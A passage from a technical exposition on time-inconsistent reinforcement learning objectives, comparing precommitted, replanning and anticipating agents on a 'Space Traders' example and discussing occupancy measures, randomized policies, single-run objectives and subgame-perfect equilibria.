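| Whole plans as options | 14 | 20 | 20 (extra state), 19 (times swapped) |

With the falling rate, the baseline ended with "indirect, direct" in all 20 runs, as the calculation predicts. With the constant rate, 13 runs ended the same way, four ended with "indirect, indirect", one ended with the best plan, and two ended with "indirect, teleport", which misses the target. The one success was probably luck, since it disappeared when the estimates became more accurate.

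**Redesigned rewards.** The agent receives −1 instead of 0 for the success objective whenever the ship is lost. The threshold of 0.88 becomes 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × (−1) = 0.76. A direct flight from A now has an expected success reward of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1, which the agent adds to the value of each route from B. The direct route from B is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so its total is −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7, below the threshold. The indirect route's total is −0.1 + 1 = 0.9, so the agent takes it.

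The penalty thus gives the agent at B some approximate information about the ships that never arrived. The true value of "direct, direct" in the new units is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62, rather than 0.7, because only 90% of ships fly the second leg, but both values happen to lie on the same side of the threshold. The remedy is also fragile. When Ding and colleagues added a state that delays the loss of a ship after a direct departure from A, the expected reward that the agent carries to B went back to 0, and all 20 runs with the falling rate ended with "indirect, direct".

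**Global statistics.** In this method the agent estimates how often it reaches each state and what it earns on voyages that miss that state. If p is the estimated probability of reaching state s, P the average reward collected by then, and E the average return of the voyages that never reach s, the agent scores action a by

p × (P + Q(s, a)) + (1 − p) × E.

This is the whole-plan evaluation, including the branches not taken, and the agent has to learn every term in it. It worked on the original problem in all 20 runs with the falling rate.

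Ding and colleagues then swapped the times for the two legs, which made "indirect, direct" the best plan, with a mean time of 15.5 against 18.7 for "direct, indirect". The method chose "direct, indirect" every time. They trace the error to exploration. While learning, the agent sometimes tries actions that do not look best, and some of these lose the ship before it reaches B. The estimate of p therefore stays below 1 even if the agent's preferred route to B is perfectly safe. The direct route home passes the threshold only if p × 0.9 is at least 0.88, so p must be at least about 0.978.

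An obvious fix is to gather the statistics only on voyages that follow the agent's current best plan. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* tried this with separate phases for gathering statistics and learning. The agent found the best plan in 13 of 20 runs on the original problem, with either learning rate, and in 6 of 20 on the swapped version with the constant rate. Most of the other runs settled on the wrong one of "direct, indirect" and "indirect, direct".

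The original problem offers a possible explanation. Suppose the agent's current plan is "indirect, direct". It always reaches B, so even under whole-plan evaluation the direct route home succeeds with probability 0.9 and is faster than the indirect one. If it flies direct from B, only the indirect route from A meets the target. Changing either choice alone therefore makes the plan worse, and the agent would have to change both together to reach "direct, indirect". Whole-plan evaluation can thus keep an agent in an inferior plan, although it never gives an agent a reason to leave the best one.

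**Whole plans as options.** In reinforcement learning, an option is a course of action that the agent commits to for several steps. Ding and colleagues made each of the nine plans an option, so the agent chose one at A and followed it to the end of the voyage. This form of precommitment, with the falling rate, succeeded in 59 of 60 runs across the three versions of the problem. But the agent learns the value of each plan separately, so the amount of learning required grows very quickly. Three actions and ten states would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans.

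### What noisy estimates contributed

An agent that uses options makes no decision at B, so its mistakes can't come from replanning or anticipation. It still chose the wrong plan in 6 of 20 runs on the original problem with a constant learning rate. Ding and colleagues attribute these failures to noise in the estimates, which the hard threshold turns into large errors.

A little noise is enough to make the agent reject the best plan, which succeeds with probability 0.9, just 0.02 above the threshold. A running average that moves 1% of the way towards each new result has a standard deviation of about 0.02 around a true rate of 0.9. The estimate for the best plan will therefore often fall below 0.88, and the agent will then reject it. The agent can also overestimate a plan. In one run, "direct, direct" twice had several lucky successes in a row, and for a while the agent ranked it first, although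 its true success rate is only 0.81.

If an agent maximises a single expected return, a small error in its estimates can only make it choose a slightly worse action. With a threshold objective, a small error can lead to a much worse choice, because two plans with nearly equal success rates can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Ding and colleagues chose a threshold objective partly because earlier work had found it sensitive to noise, so a smoother objective would probably be less affected. They expect noise to be worse in larger problems, where a neural network has to approximate the estimates.

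Noise and inconsistency need separate remedies, since lowering the learning rate fixed the noise but made the inconsistency more visible. To avoid the inconsistency, Ding and colleagues recommend methods that directly adjust a whole policy to improve its overall score, instead of choosing actions state by state. They suggest that learning the full distribution of returns, not only the average, might help with both problems. They also describe K-learning, which Vincent proposed in 2024. It usually finds the best plan in problems like this one by making its estimates depend on the entire trajectory so far, but its simplest form needs memory that grows exponentially with the number of states.

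### Tail optimality and preference consistency

An agent that maximises expected return can follow a plan that is best from the start and also choose, at every state, what is best from there. If it maximises a nonlinear function of expected return instead, it may have to give up one or both. *Tail optimality and preferences consistency for intertemporal optimization problems* (Vigna, 2021) treats these as two properties, one of plans and the other of agents.

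A plan is tail-optimal at time t if following it from t to the end achieves the best possible score, with the objective applied from t. An agent is preference-consistent at time t if its action at t is the first action of a plan that is best from t. Preference consistency is a weaker condition because the agent need not follow the rest of that plan. Each property is global if it holds at every time and in every state, and local if it holds at one time.

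In Space Traders there are only two decisions to check. At B a single action remains, so the two properties coincide there.

| Agent and its actual behaviour | Tail-optimal at A? | Preference-consistent at A? | Both at B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted: direct, indirect | yes | yes | no |
| Replanning: direct, direct | no | yes | yes |
| Anticipating: indirect, direct | no | no | yes |

The replanning agent is preference-consistent because it always takes the first step of the plan it currently ranks highest, but it ends up with a voyage it would have rejected at A. The anticipating agent departs from its own ranking at A by not taking the direct flight that starts its highest-ranked plan.

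Vigna works in continuous time, where an agent adjusts its choice at every moment, so there is no last decision like the one at B. The objective is an ordinary expectation plus a nonlinear function of expected final wealth. In general, the precommitted agent is preference-consistent and its behaviour is tail-optimal at the start, but neither is true afterwards. The replanning agent is preference-consistent at every moment, but its behaviour is never tail-optimal. The anticipating agent never has either property. Vigna also proves that, under certain conditions, no plan can be tail-optimal throughout unless the objective is linear.

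An investor who maximises mean final wealth minus c times its variance shows how far apart the three can be. Suppose there is no interest, a risky asset grows by 8% a year on average with a volatility of 20%, the investor can borrow freely, and the horizon is ten years. With c = 0.01, the formulas that Vigna collects give these amounts to hold in the risky asset:

- precommitted: about 495 at the start, and from then on 495 minus twice whatever the investor has gained, so more after losses
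- replanning: about 495 at the start, 223 after five years, and close to 100 near the end
- anticipating: 100 throughout

The precommitted and replanning investors start by investing the same amount, because both take the first action of the plan that is best at the start. The anticipating investor takes about a fifth as much risk. The replanning investor recalculates over a shorter horizon each time, so it never carries out the plan behind the initial 495. Vigna compares this agent to receding-horizon control in engineering, where a controller repeatedly solves a planning problem and carries out only the first step.

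Which strategy does better depends on the measure. Vigna cites a comparison by van Staden, Dang and Forsyth in which all three strategies have the same mean final wealth. Precommitment had the lowest variance and the highest median, but also a greater risk of very bad outcomes, which fits with buying more after losses. The anticipating strategy had a lower variance than the replanning one. In an earlier paper that re-evaluated the strategies at each moment, Vigna found that the anticipating investor does better than the replanning investor until a certain time and worse afterwards.

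The anticipating agent has both properties globally, but for a different objective. In the investment problem, its behaviour also maximises an ordinary expectation, that of −e^(−2cX), where X is final wealth. In Vigna's view, this kind of consistency requires giving up the original objective. In Space Traders, too, an ordinary reward that led to the anticipating agent's behaviour would have to reward something other than safe, quick voyages. No weighted sum with positive weights on success and speed can make the agent's plan, "indirect, direct", the best one, since "direct, indirect" is equally safe and faster.

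### What "time-consistent" means

Authors use the term "time-consistent" for problems, plans and agents, and Vigna's two properties help explain why they can disagree about it. Applied to a problem, it usually means that the plan that is best at the start stays best, so dynamic programming works. Space Traders with a threshold of 0.88 is time-inconsistent in this sense, regardless of which agent is acting.

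Applied to a strategy, "time-consistent" often means only that the action depends on the current time and state, and not on where or when the agent made its plan. The precommitted agent fails this standard, because it flies indirect from B if its voyage began at A but direct if it began at B. The replanning and anticipating agents both pass, because each flies direct from B in either case. Vigna points out that both strategies are called "time-consistent" in the literature on investment. Pedersen and Peskir's 2017 work on what they call dynamic optimality uses the term for the replanning strategy. A larger group of papers uses it for the anticipating strategy, which goes by names such as "consistent planning" and "equilibrium strategy".

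A paper that recommends a time-consistent strategy may therefore be recommending one that meets the target in 19.9 units of time, or one that takes 12.61 units and misses it. These papers would describe the plan that meets the target in 14.5 units as time-inconsistent.

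## The best plan from the start state, and when it needs randomness or memory

A precommitted agent in Space Traders needs 14.5 units of time on average if it has to choose among the nine deterministic plans. It can do better by tossing a coin before it leaves, but remembering earlier parts of the voyage would not help. An outer objective f(J), judged from the start state of a finite discounted problem, never requires memory as long as the agent may randomise. The literature often links nonlinear objectives with memory, which is correct for inner objectives. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* argues that the best policy can depend on the rewards the agent has already received, and Vamplew and colleagues write that the agent must take those rewards into account.

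### Why memory cannot improve the expected returns

Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected returns, and so the same f(J) for every f. We only need to count how often a policy takes each action in each state, because the environment determines how often each next state follows. We write μ(s, a) for the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s, and μ(s) for the total over all actions in s.

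Now take any policy, with any amount of memory, and build a stationary one from its averages:

π̃(a | s) = μ(s, a) / μ(s).

In each state, the new policy takes each action in the same proportion as the old policy did on average. To check that the two have the same occupancy measure, count the visits to a state s′. A run can start there, with probability p₀(s′). Any other visit comes one step after a visit to some state s, so it counts for γ times as much:

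μ(s′) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ μ(s, a) × P(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over all s and a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′. The equation holds even for a policy with memory, because the environment responds only to the current state and action. Replacing μ(s, a) with μ(s) × π̃(a | s) gives one linear equation per state, and the old policy's memory no longer appears in any of them. With γ below 1, these equations have exactly one solution. The new policy's visits satisfy the same equations, so the two occupancy measures are equal.

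Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, illustrate this with a single state and two actions, "continue" and "stop". Suppose a policy continues twice and then stops, which requires it to count. With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of visits is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, of which 1.9 go to "continue" and 0.81 to "stop". A stationary policy that continues with probability 1.9 / 2.71, about 0.70, at every step has the same discounted visits to each action, so its expected return is the same under every reward function. However, every run of the counting policy has three steps, while only about 15% of the stationary policy's runs do.

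Laroche and colleagues knew of the result only from unpublished lecture notes and believed that nobody had formally proved it. But a proof seems to have existed already, since *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits one to Borkar in 1988. Laroche and colleagues extend the result to infinite state spaces and to undiscounted problems in which the expected numbers of visits do not become too large. Space Traders is undiscounted but qualifies, because a ship visits each planet at most once before the voyage ends. If a run always stops after a fixed number of steps, the state has to include the number of steps remaining.

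### A coin toss in Space Traders

Suppose the ship always takes the indirect route home. On the way out, it teleports with probability q and otherwise takes the indirect route. Teleporting out gives a success probability of 0.85 and a mean time of 8.5, while going indirect gives 1 and 22. Together,

success = 0.85q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.15q

mean time = 8.5q + 22(1 − q) = 22 − 13.5q.

The target of 0.88 allows q to be at most 0.8. With q = 0.8, the expected returns are (0.88, −11.2), so the ship saves 3.3 units of time, or 23%, compared with the best deterministic plan. No other policy that meets the target is faster, with or without memory.

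Randomising helps because the indirect route out adds less time per percentage point of success than the direct flight. Starting from "teleport, indirect", switching to a direct flight out adds 5 percentage points of success and 6 units of time, or 1.2 units per point. Switching to the indirect route out adds 15 points and 13.5 units, or 0.9 units per point. A deterministic agent needs only three more points, so it takes the direct flight, which adds less time in total. A randomising agent can take the indirect route out with probability 0.2, which adds exactly three points and an average of 2.7 units of time.

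Vamplew and colleagues describe a similar mixture in which the ship teleports out with probability 0.65. Its expected returns are (0.9025, −13.225), which are better than the best deterministic plan's in both success probability and time. It takes about 2 units longer than the 0.8 mixture because its success probability exceeds the 0.88 target by more than 2 percentage points. Their formula for the objective requires a success probability strictly above 0.88, although their text says "at least". Under the strict version there is no best plan, because the agent can bring q arbitrarily close to 0.8 but can't reach it.

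The coin matters only at A, because the ship always takes the same route from B. In general, an agent could also toss a coin once and follow one of two complete plans, but it would have to remember the result. The stationary policy that matches this mixture of plans randomises at each state, but not always with the coin's odds. Suppose half of all ships go indirect both ways and half teleport both ways. All of the first group reach B, but only 85% of the second do, so 0.5 / 0.925, or 54%, of the ships at B belong to the first group. The stationary policy therefore goes indirect from B with probability 0.54. Some of its ships go out indirect and teleport home, which no ship in the mixture does, but both policies succeed with probability 0.861 and take 11 units on average.

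An agent rarely needs many randomised choices. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* cites a 1995 result by Feinberg and Shwartz for agents that maximise one expected return subject to limits on m other expected returns. If at least one policy meets the limits, m randomised choices are enough, although the policy may have to vary with time at first. Space Traders has one limit and needs one randomised choice.

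### The best policy depends on the start state

With an ordinary expected return, one stationary policy is best from every start state. With f(J), a stationary policy is still enough for any one start state, but which policy is best can depend on the start state. If a voyage begins at B, the best policy teleports with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes indirect, which succeeds with probability 0.88 and takes 2 units on average, but if the voyage begins at A, the best policy always goes indirect from B.

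Randomising therefore does not remove the inconsistency. A replanning agent that can randomise uses the 0.8 mixture at A and, if it reaches B, uses it again there. It succeeds with probability 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.774, more than 10 percentage points below the target, and takes 2.4 + 0.88 × 2 = 4.16 units. The precommitted agent has to keep using the policy it chose for A, but it does not need to remember anything about its voyage.

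### When memory helps

In the survey's example supporting its claim about memory, f is the smaller of two returns. An agent reaches a state after collecting either (5, 0) or (3, 3), and can then add either (4, 4) or (0, 5). The survey's recommended policy adds (0, 5) after (5, 0) and (4, 4) after (3, 3). If the two histories are equally likely, the possible policies score as follows.

| Policy | Expected returns | Minimum of the expected returns | Expected minimum |
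|---|---|---|---|
| always add (4, 4) | (8, 5.5) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| always add (0, 5) | (4, 6.5) | 4 | 4 |
| toss a fair coin | (6, 6) | 6 | 4.75 |
| choose by history | (6, 6) | 6 | 6 |

When the minimum is taken outside the expectation, an agent that can randomise gains nothing from memory. The survey shows that, for any increasing f, such an agent needs only mixtures of deterministic stationary policies.

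Memory does help if the agent may use only deterministic policies. In the table, the best deterministic policy scores 5.5 without memory and 6 with it. The history is random, so the agent can base its choice on it as it would on a coin flip. Counting steps can have the same effect. The survey adapts an example by White from 1982, with one state and three actions that earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With γ = 0.9, always taking the third action yields (10, 10), while alternating between the first two yields about (15.8, 14.2). Choosing between those two with a fair coin at every step yields (15, 15) in expectation.

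Designers can have good reasons to rule out randomness. The survey mentions that it may be inappropriate to choose a patient's treatment by a coin toss, and Vamplew and colleagues point out that users may want more consistent results than a mixture of very different plans can give. Designers who exclude randomness for such reasons may have to give the agent a memory because of that restriction, not because of the outer objective.

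Memory also helps when the objective is an inner one, E[f(G)]. In the last column of the table, no policy without memory scores above 5.5, whether or not it randomises. The agent needs to remember only a summary of its past rewards. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, use a running total called the stock, which the agent updates after each reward r from c to (c + r)/γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 9 adds 10 to the stock at the next step, because it counts as much as a reward of 10 received then. If v is the return still to come, the return of the whole run is γᵗ(c + v). Dynamic programming then works again for policies that depend on both the state and the stock. If the discount factor changes over time, the policy must also depend on the time step.

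### Objectives that judge a few runs

The occupancy measure is an expectation, so an objective that depends on it judges the average of infinitely many runs. A designer may instead care about the visits that the agent actually makes in n runs. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, write this objective as

E[ F(dₙ) ],

where dₙ gives the share of time spent in each state over n independent runs of the same policy, and F is nonlinear. With n = 1 this is an inner objective applied to a vector of visits. As n grows, dₙ approaches its expectation and the objective approaches the outer one. If F is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that the outer score is at least as high as the expected score for n runs, so it can overstate how well a run will go.

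Mutti and colleagues ask how much an agent loses if it optimises the outer objective when n runs will decide its score. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

4LT √( 2S log(4T/δ) / n ),

where L limits how fast F can change, T is the number of steps in a run and S is the number of states. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but it is very loose. With L = 1, three states, six steps and δ = 0.05, it is about 146 for a single run, although the loss cannot exceed 2. It takes more than 5,000 runs for the bound to fall below 2, so it does not show that the loss is large in any particular problem.

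Their experiments provide better evidence of that. They compared the two kinds of optimal policy in three small problems, scoring 1,000 separate runs in each. They computed the policies for a single run by dynamic programming over complete histories.

- In the exploration problem, the agent had six steps in which to visit three states as evenly as possible. The policy with memory did so perfectly in every run. The policy for infinitely many runs randomised in all three states and sometimes produced uneven visits.
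- In the investment problem, the agent chose between safe and risky assets over five steps. The policy with memory could react to gains and losses so far, and it scored significantly better on a measure of bad outcomes.
- In the imitation problem, an expert spent a third of its time in one state and two thirds in another. Over 12 steps, the policy with memory matched these shares exactly, while the other policy sometimes missed them.

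Mutti and colleagues chose these problems for their simplicity, and the results do not tell us how often the difference matters in larger ones.

Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, prove that the same need for memory can arise in a discounted run that never ends. Their example works like a corridor between two halls. A robot starts in one of the halls at random, returns to the corridor after each visit, and chooses which hall to enter next. Its score is the sum of the squares of the two halls' discounted shares of the run, so a lower score means more even visits. With γ = 0.9, the best possible scores for a single run are:

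- 0.1530 for a stationary policy, which can do no better than toss a fair coin each time
- 0.1435 for a policy that also knows the time, and can follow a balanced schedule but cannot correct for the random start
- 0.1385 for a policy that remembers where it started, and can divide the discounted visits equally

If the score applied to the expected visits instead, the coin-tossing policy would also reach 0.1385.

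### Longer runs do not always replace more runs

Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) show in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* that, depending on the problem, the difference between one run and many can persist even when runs are infinitely long. Mutti and colleagues suggest that it fades as runs approach that length. In one example from Santos and colleagues, the agent leaves the start state for one of two other states, with a probability set by its policy, and stays there for ever. Its score is the sum of the squares of its state occupancies, which are scaled to add up to 1, and lower is better.

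With γ = 0.9 and a fair coin, the expected occupancies are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, which score 0.415. In any single run, one of the last two is 0.9 and the other is 0, so the score is 0.82. With K runs, the expected score is 0.415 + 0.405/K, which is still 0.4555 for ten runs. Santos and colleagues prove that, for every function with at least some minimum curvature, the gap between the expected score over K runs and the score of the expected occupancies is at least a constant divided by K. The constant depends on how much the occupancies vary between runs, and is zero if they do not vary.

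Discounting can cause a gap even if the agent never gets stuck, because early steps count for most of the score. With γ = 0.9, the first ten steps of an infinite run carry 65% of the total weight, so chance events in those steps do not average out. If the objective uses undiscounted long-run averages, the gap disappears in problems where, under any given policy, every run eventually settles into the same group of states. It can persist where runs of the same policy may end up in different groups.

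Santos and colleagues measured how a fixed policy's score depends on the number of runs, but did not look for the best policy. They used three small environments with 100 random seeds. As γ approached 1, the gap between scores for different numbers of runs vanished in two environments but remained in the third, where runs got stuck in different states. When they added a little noise, so that the agent could move from any state to any other, the long-run gap vanished there too, but the discounted gaps remained.

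### Planning for a single run

To find good policies through online planning, Santos and colleagues include the discounted visits so far in the state, much as an agent with an inner objective includes its past rewards. The last state of the run then determines the whole score, so ordinary dynamic programming applies and a deterministic policy is enough. Randomness therefore helps under a single-run objective only when the agent lacks the memory it needs.

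However, the number of possible visit records grows very quickly with the length of the run. Santos and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. In their proof, an agent goes through a list of numbers, decides whether to include each one, and receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between its total and a target. It can reach a penalty of zero exactly when some of the numbers add up to the target, and deciding whether they do is the subset-sum problem.

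Their agent plans at each step instead of solving the whole problem in advance. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the most promising ones. They gave it 4,000 search iterations per step and compared it with a random policy and with the best stationary policy for the expected visits. The table shows average scores over ten runs with γ = 0.9, where lower is better.

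| Task | Environment | Random | Best for expected visits | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | small example | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Exploration | FrozenLake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Exploration | Taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Exploration | mountain car | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation | small example | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Imitation | FrozenLake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitation | Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
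| Imitation | mountain car | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Worst of three costs | small example | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.07 |

FrozenLake, Taxi and mountain car are standard test environments. Tree search scored better in eight of the nine cases and tied in the other. It needs a simulator of the environment, and its record of visits has an entry for every state and action, which may be impractical in large problems. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of memory from the effect of planning for the right objective, since the tree-search agent uses both.

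### Optimising an average when there is only one run

An agent that runs only once can still have reason to care about an average over many runs. For example, someone who sends a single ship can reasonably want its probability of getting home to be at least 0.88. In their list of common objectives, Mutti and colleagues find that when an agent maximises an ordinary expected return, a limit on an expected cost does not depend on the number of runs. The ship's target is a limit of this kind.

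The result changes if the target applies to the share of ships that actually return. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) notes that a mixture of plans achieves its intended average only over many runs. If 20 ships each follow the 0.8 mixture, at least 18 must return to reach 88%, and the fleet will fall short about 44% of the time.

For objectives about balance, the average outcome may not match the outcome of any run. Suppose the numbers in the subset-sum problem are 3, 5 and 9, and the target is 7. No selection adds up to 7. An agent that includes each number with probability 7/17 has an expected total of 7, so its outer penalty is zero. But its average penalty per run is about 28, while an agent that always picks 3 and 5 has a penalty of 1. The first agent's errors largely cancel out only if many runs contribute to a common total.

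Mutti and colleagues give the examples of a trading strategy that an investor uses once and a robot that trains in a simulator before working in the real world. Even thousands of training runs do not make an outer objective appropriate for the robot if its owner will judge it on a single run.

The coin toss is also a problem for a single ship, because an agent that re-evaluates after the toss would rather toss again, whatever the result. Before the toss, the 0.8 mixture succeeds with probability 0.88 and takes 11.2 units on average. If the coin selects teleporting, the success probability drops to 0.85, which is below the target. If it selects the indirect route, the voyage is safe but takes 22 units.

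## Anticipating one's own later choices

Economists model an anticipating agent as a series of players, one for each time step. Each player chooses the action at its own step, scores the result from the state it is in, and takes the later players' behaviour as given.

### One player for each step

Write Jₙ(x, π) for the score of policy π when the agent applies its objective at step n in state x. A policy π̂ is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if

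Jₙ(x, a then π̂) ≤ Jₙ(x, π̂)

for every step n, state x and action a, where "a then π̂" means taking action a at step n and following π̂ from the next step on. No single player can then gain by changing its own action. A player's action affects which states the later players will face, but not what they would do in any given state.

The condition covers every state, even those that π̂ never reaches. *On the Equilibrium Strategies for Time-Inconsistent Problems in Continuous Time* (He and Jiang, 2021) proposes excluding those states, because the present player has no reason to care what a later player would do there.

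With finitely many steps, states and actions, backward induction finds an equilibrium. One picks the best action for the last player in every state, then the best action for the player before, given what the last player will do, and so on back to the start. This is how the anticipating agent in Space Traders arrived at "indirect, direct".

The economist Robert Strotz proposed the idea in the 1950s. Possamaï and Rossato recount that he advised an agent in this position to choose the best plan among those it will actually follow. Strotz was concerned with discounting, and Hernández and Possamaï (2021), in *Me, myself and I*, credit him with proving that preferences over time are consistent only if the agent discounts exponentially at a constant rate. Pollak, and later Peleg and Yaari, turned his idea into a formal game between an agent's successive selves, and Selten introduced the term "subgame-perfect".

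For a long time, researchers solved such games separately for each objective. *A Theory of Time Inconsistent Optimal Control* (Björk and Murgoci, 2008) gave a general method that covers nonlinear functions of an expectation. It lists three responses to inconsistency: dismissing the problem as silly (the "easy way"), precommitment, and the game between selves.

### The extended Bellman system

Björk and Murgoci's method applies to objectives of the form E[F(X)] + f(E[X]), where X is the final outcome. The agent needs two functions of the current state. The first, Vₙ(x), is the equilibrium score from state x at step n. The second, mₙ(x), is the expected final outcome from there if the players at step n and later all follow the equilibrium. Write x′ for the next state. The two functions satisfy

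Vₙ(x) = max over actions a of { E[Vₙ₊₁(x′)] + f(E[mₙ₊₁(x′)]) − E[f(mₙ₊₁(x′))] }

mₙ(x) = E[mₙ₊₁(x′)], under the action that attains the maximum.

After the last step, the expected outcome is the state itself, so m(x) = x and V(x) = F(x) + f(x).

The last two terms in the equation for V are a correction. Each possible next player's score includes f applied to that player's own expected outcome, so averaging these scores gives E[F(X)] + E[f(mₙ₊₁(x′))]. The present player's score applies f to the overall expected outcome instead. The correction therefore subtracts the average of f and adds f of the average. If f is linear, the two terms cancel and the ordinary Bellman recursion remains.

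For an investor who values the mean minus c times the variance, f(y) = cy², and the correction equals −c times the variance of mₙ₊₁(x′). That variance is the part of the total variance that comes from not yet knowing which branch the agent will enter. The later players don't count it because they already know their branch when they act.

Björk and Murgoci point out that the system is circular, since V depends on m, m depends on the policy, and the policy comes from maximising V. In discrete time this is easy to resolve, because a backward pass has already computed mₙ₊₁ by the time it reaches step n. In continuous time, one must solve for V, m and the policy together.

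### Two bets in a row

Suppose an investor makes two bets, one after the other. Each unit staked gains 1.5 or loses 0.5 with equal probability, so a stake of u has a mean gain of 0.5u and a variance of u². The investor may stake any amount. If X is the total gain, the score is

E[X] − 0.025 × (E[X²] − (E[X])²),

so F(x) = x − 0.025x² and f(y) = 0.025y².

The second player already has some gain x from the first bet, which adds to the mean but not to the variance. It therefore chooses the stake u that maximises 0.5u − 0.025u², which is 10 whatever x is. That stake adds 5 to the mean and 100 to the variance, so V₁(x) = x + 2.5 and m₁(x) = x + 5.

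For the first player, the average of V₁ is 0.5u + 2.5, which grows without limit as the stake u increases. An agent using the ordinary Bellman recursion would therefore stake as much as it could, because V₁ leaves out the risk of the first bet. The correction accounts for this risk by subtracting 0.025 times the variance of m₁, which is u². The first player then maximises 0.5u + 2.5 − 0.025u², so it stakes 10 and gets a score of 5.

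The precommitted investor chooses all the stakes at once, planning to bet 12.5 first, then 5 after a win or 15 after a loss. The replanning investor also bets 12.5 first, but then bets 10 in either case.

| Investor | First stake | After a win | After a loss | E[X] | E[X²] | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 12.5 | 5 | 15 | 11.25 | 351.56 | 225 | 5.625 |
| Anticipating | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 300 | 200 | 5 |
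| Replanning | 12.5 | 10 | 10 | 11.25 | 382.81 | 256.25 | 4.84 |

Staking less after a win and more after a loss reduces the overall variance by bringing the two branches closer together. No later player has a reason to do this, because in either branch the precommitted stake adds 1.875 to the later player's score, while a stake of 10 adds 2.5. The anticipating investor knows that its successor will not narrow the gap between the branches, so it does so itself by staking less at the start. It scores lower than the precommitted investor, but its largest possible loss is 10 rather than 13.75.

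### Fewer options can be better

Losing an option can help an agent that optimises a nonlinear function of expected return and anticipates its own later choices, because its later self might have used that option against its earlier self's wishes. It never helps an agent that maximises ordinary expected return, since that agent could have ignored the option anyway.

Suppose a rule forbids the investor to stake more than 5 after a win. The second player then stakes 5 after a win and still stakes 10 after a loss, so the first player's best stake becomes 11.25. The mean gain is 9.375 and the variance is 162.5, which raises the score from 5 to about 5.31. Similarly, removing the direct route home in Space Traders would cut an anticipating ship's travel time from 19.9 units to 14.5.

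The effect on the score depends on which restriction is chosen. Capping the second stake at 5 after either a win or a loss would lower the score to 4.375, because it removes risk without bringing the branches closer together.

### No equilibrium, or several

With infinitely many actions, a player may be able to get ever closer to the best possible score though no action reaches it. This happens in Space Traders if the success probability must be strictly above 0.88. Björk and Murgoci's later discrete-time paper left open when an equilibrium exists. *Existence of Markov equilibrium control in discrete time* (Bayraktar and Han, 2023) gives a sufficient condition for problems with a fixed number of steps. It requires, among other things, that costs have a lower bound and that the probabilities of the next state change continuously with the action. The set of actions need not be bounded, which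 matters for investors who can stake any amount.

A problem without a last step can lack a deterministic stationary equilibrium, even with only one state and two actions. Suppose that at every step, action A gives 1 to the first user and action B gives 1 to the second, the discount factor is 0.9, and the score is the product of the users' expected returns. If all later players choose A, the present player gets returns of (10, 0) and a score of 0 by choosing A, but returns of (9, 1) and a score of 9 by choosing B, so it chooses B. By the same reasoning, it chooses A if all later players choose B. Neither "always A" nor "always B" is therefore an equilibrium, and there are no other deterministic stationary policies.

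If the players may use the time step but not randomise, alternating between A and B is an equilibrium with a score of 24.93, and so is alternating in the opposite order. If they may randomise, tossing a fair coin at every step is an equilibrium with a score of 25.

The same problem can also have several equilibria with very different scores. In the earlier example with a success threshold of 0.5, the player that chooses between a success probability of 0.4 and giving up misses the threshold either way, so both choices are equilibria. Choosing 0.4 brings the overall success probability to 0.5, while giving up brings it only to 0.3. Strotz's advice to take the best plan that the agent will follow would select the choice of 0.4, but the definition of equilibrium allows both.

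These problems also arise outside contrived examples. Hernández and Possamaï cite a finding by Vieille and Weibull that, with non-exponential discounting and no last step, there are usually several equilibria with different payoffs. They also cite a mean-variance investment problem with more than one equilibrium, and a problem about when to stop that has none. They prove that a unique equilibrium exists under certain conditions, including that the agent can influence the average direction of the process but not its volatility.

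### The dispute over continuous time

Researchers agree on the definition of equilibrium in discrete time. In continuous time, a player who controls a single instant has no effect on the outcome, so almost any policy would qualify as an equilibrium if the definition only required that no player could gain by deviating.

The usual solution is to let a player deviate for a short period of length h, divide the resulting gain by h, and require that the limit as h goes to zero not be positive. Policies that meet this condition are called weak equilibria. As Björk and colleagues acknowledge, a limit of zero need not mean that the policy is best. If a deviation gains h², for example, dividing by h leaves h, which goes to zero, so the policy meets the condition even though the deviation is an improvement for every positive h.

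Huang and Zhou therefore proposed strong equilibria, in which no deviation improves the player's objective once h is small enough. This condition is very demanding. He and Jiang prove that three standard investment and consumption problems, one of them with a mean-variance objective, have no strong equilibrium that is sufficiently smooth. But if a player can deviate only by holding its action constant for the short period, the known mean-variance solution is a strong equilibrium.

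He and Jiang suggest a compromise they call regular equilibrium. It compares scores directly, as the strong version does, but only for deviations whose first action differs from the policy's. The known solutions to two of the three problems pass this test, but the solution to the third, about consumption with a bequest, does not.

### Learning an equilibrium

Policy iteration is a standard method in reinforcement learning. It calculates the returns of the current policy, switches every state to the action that scores best if the agent follows the current policy afterwards, and repeats. With an ordinary expected return, no round makes the policy worse in any state. With an inconsistent objective this guarantee fails, because the method updates the actions in all states at once, choosing each as if the others would stay the same.

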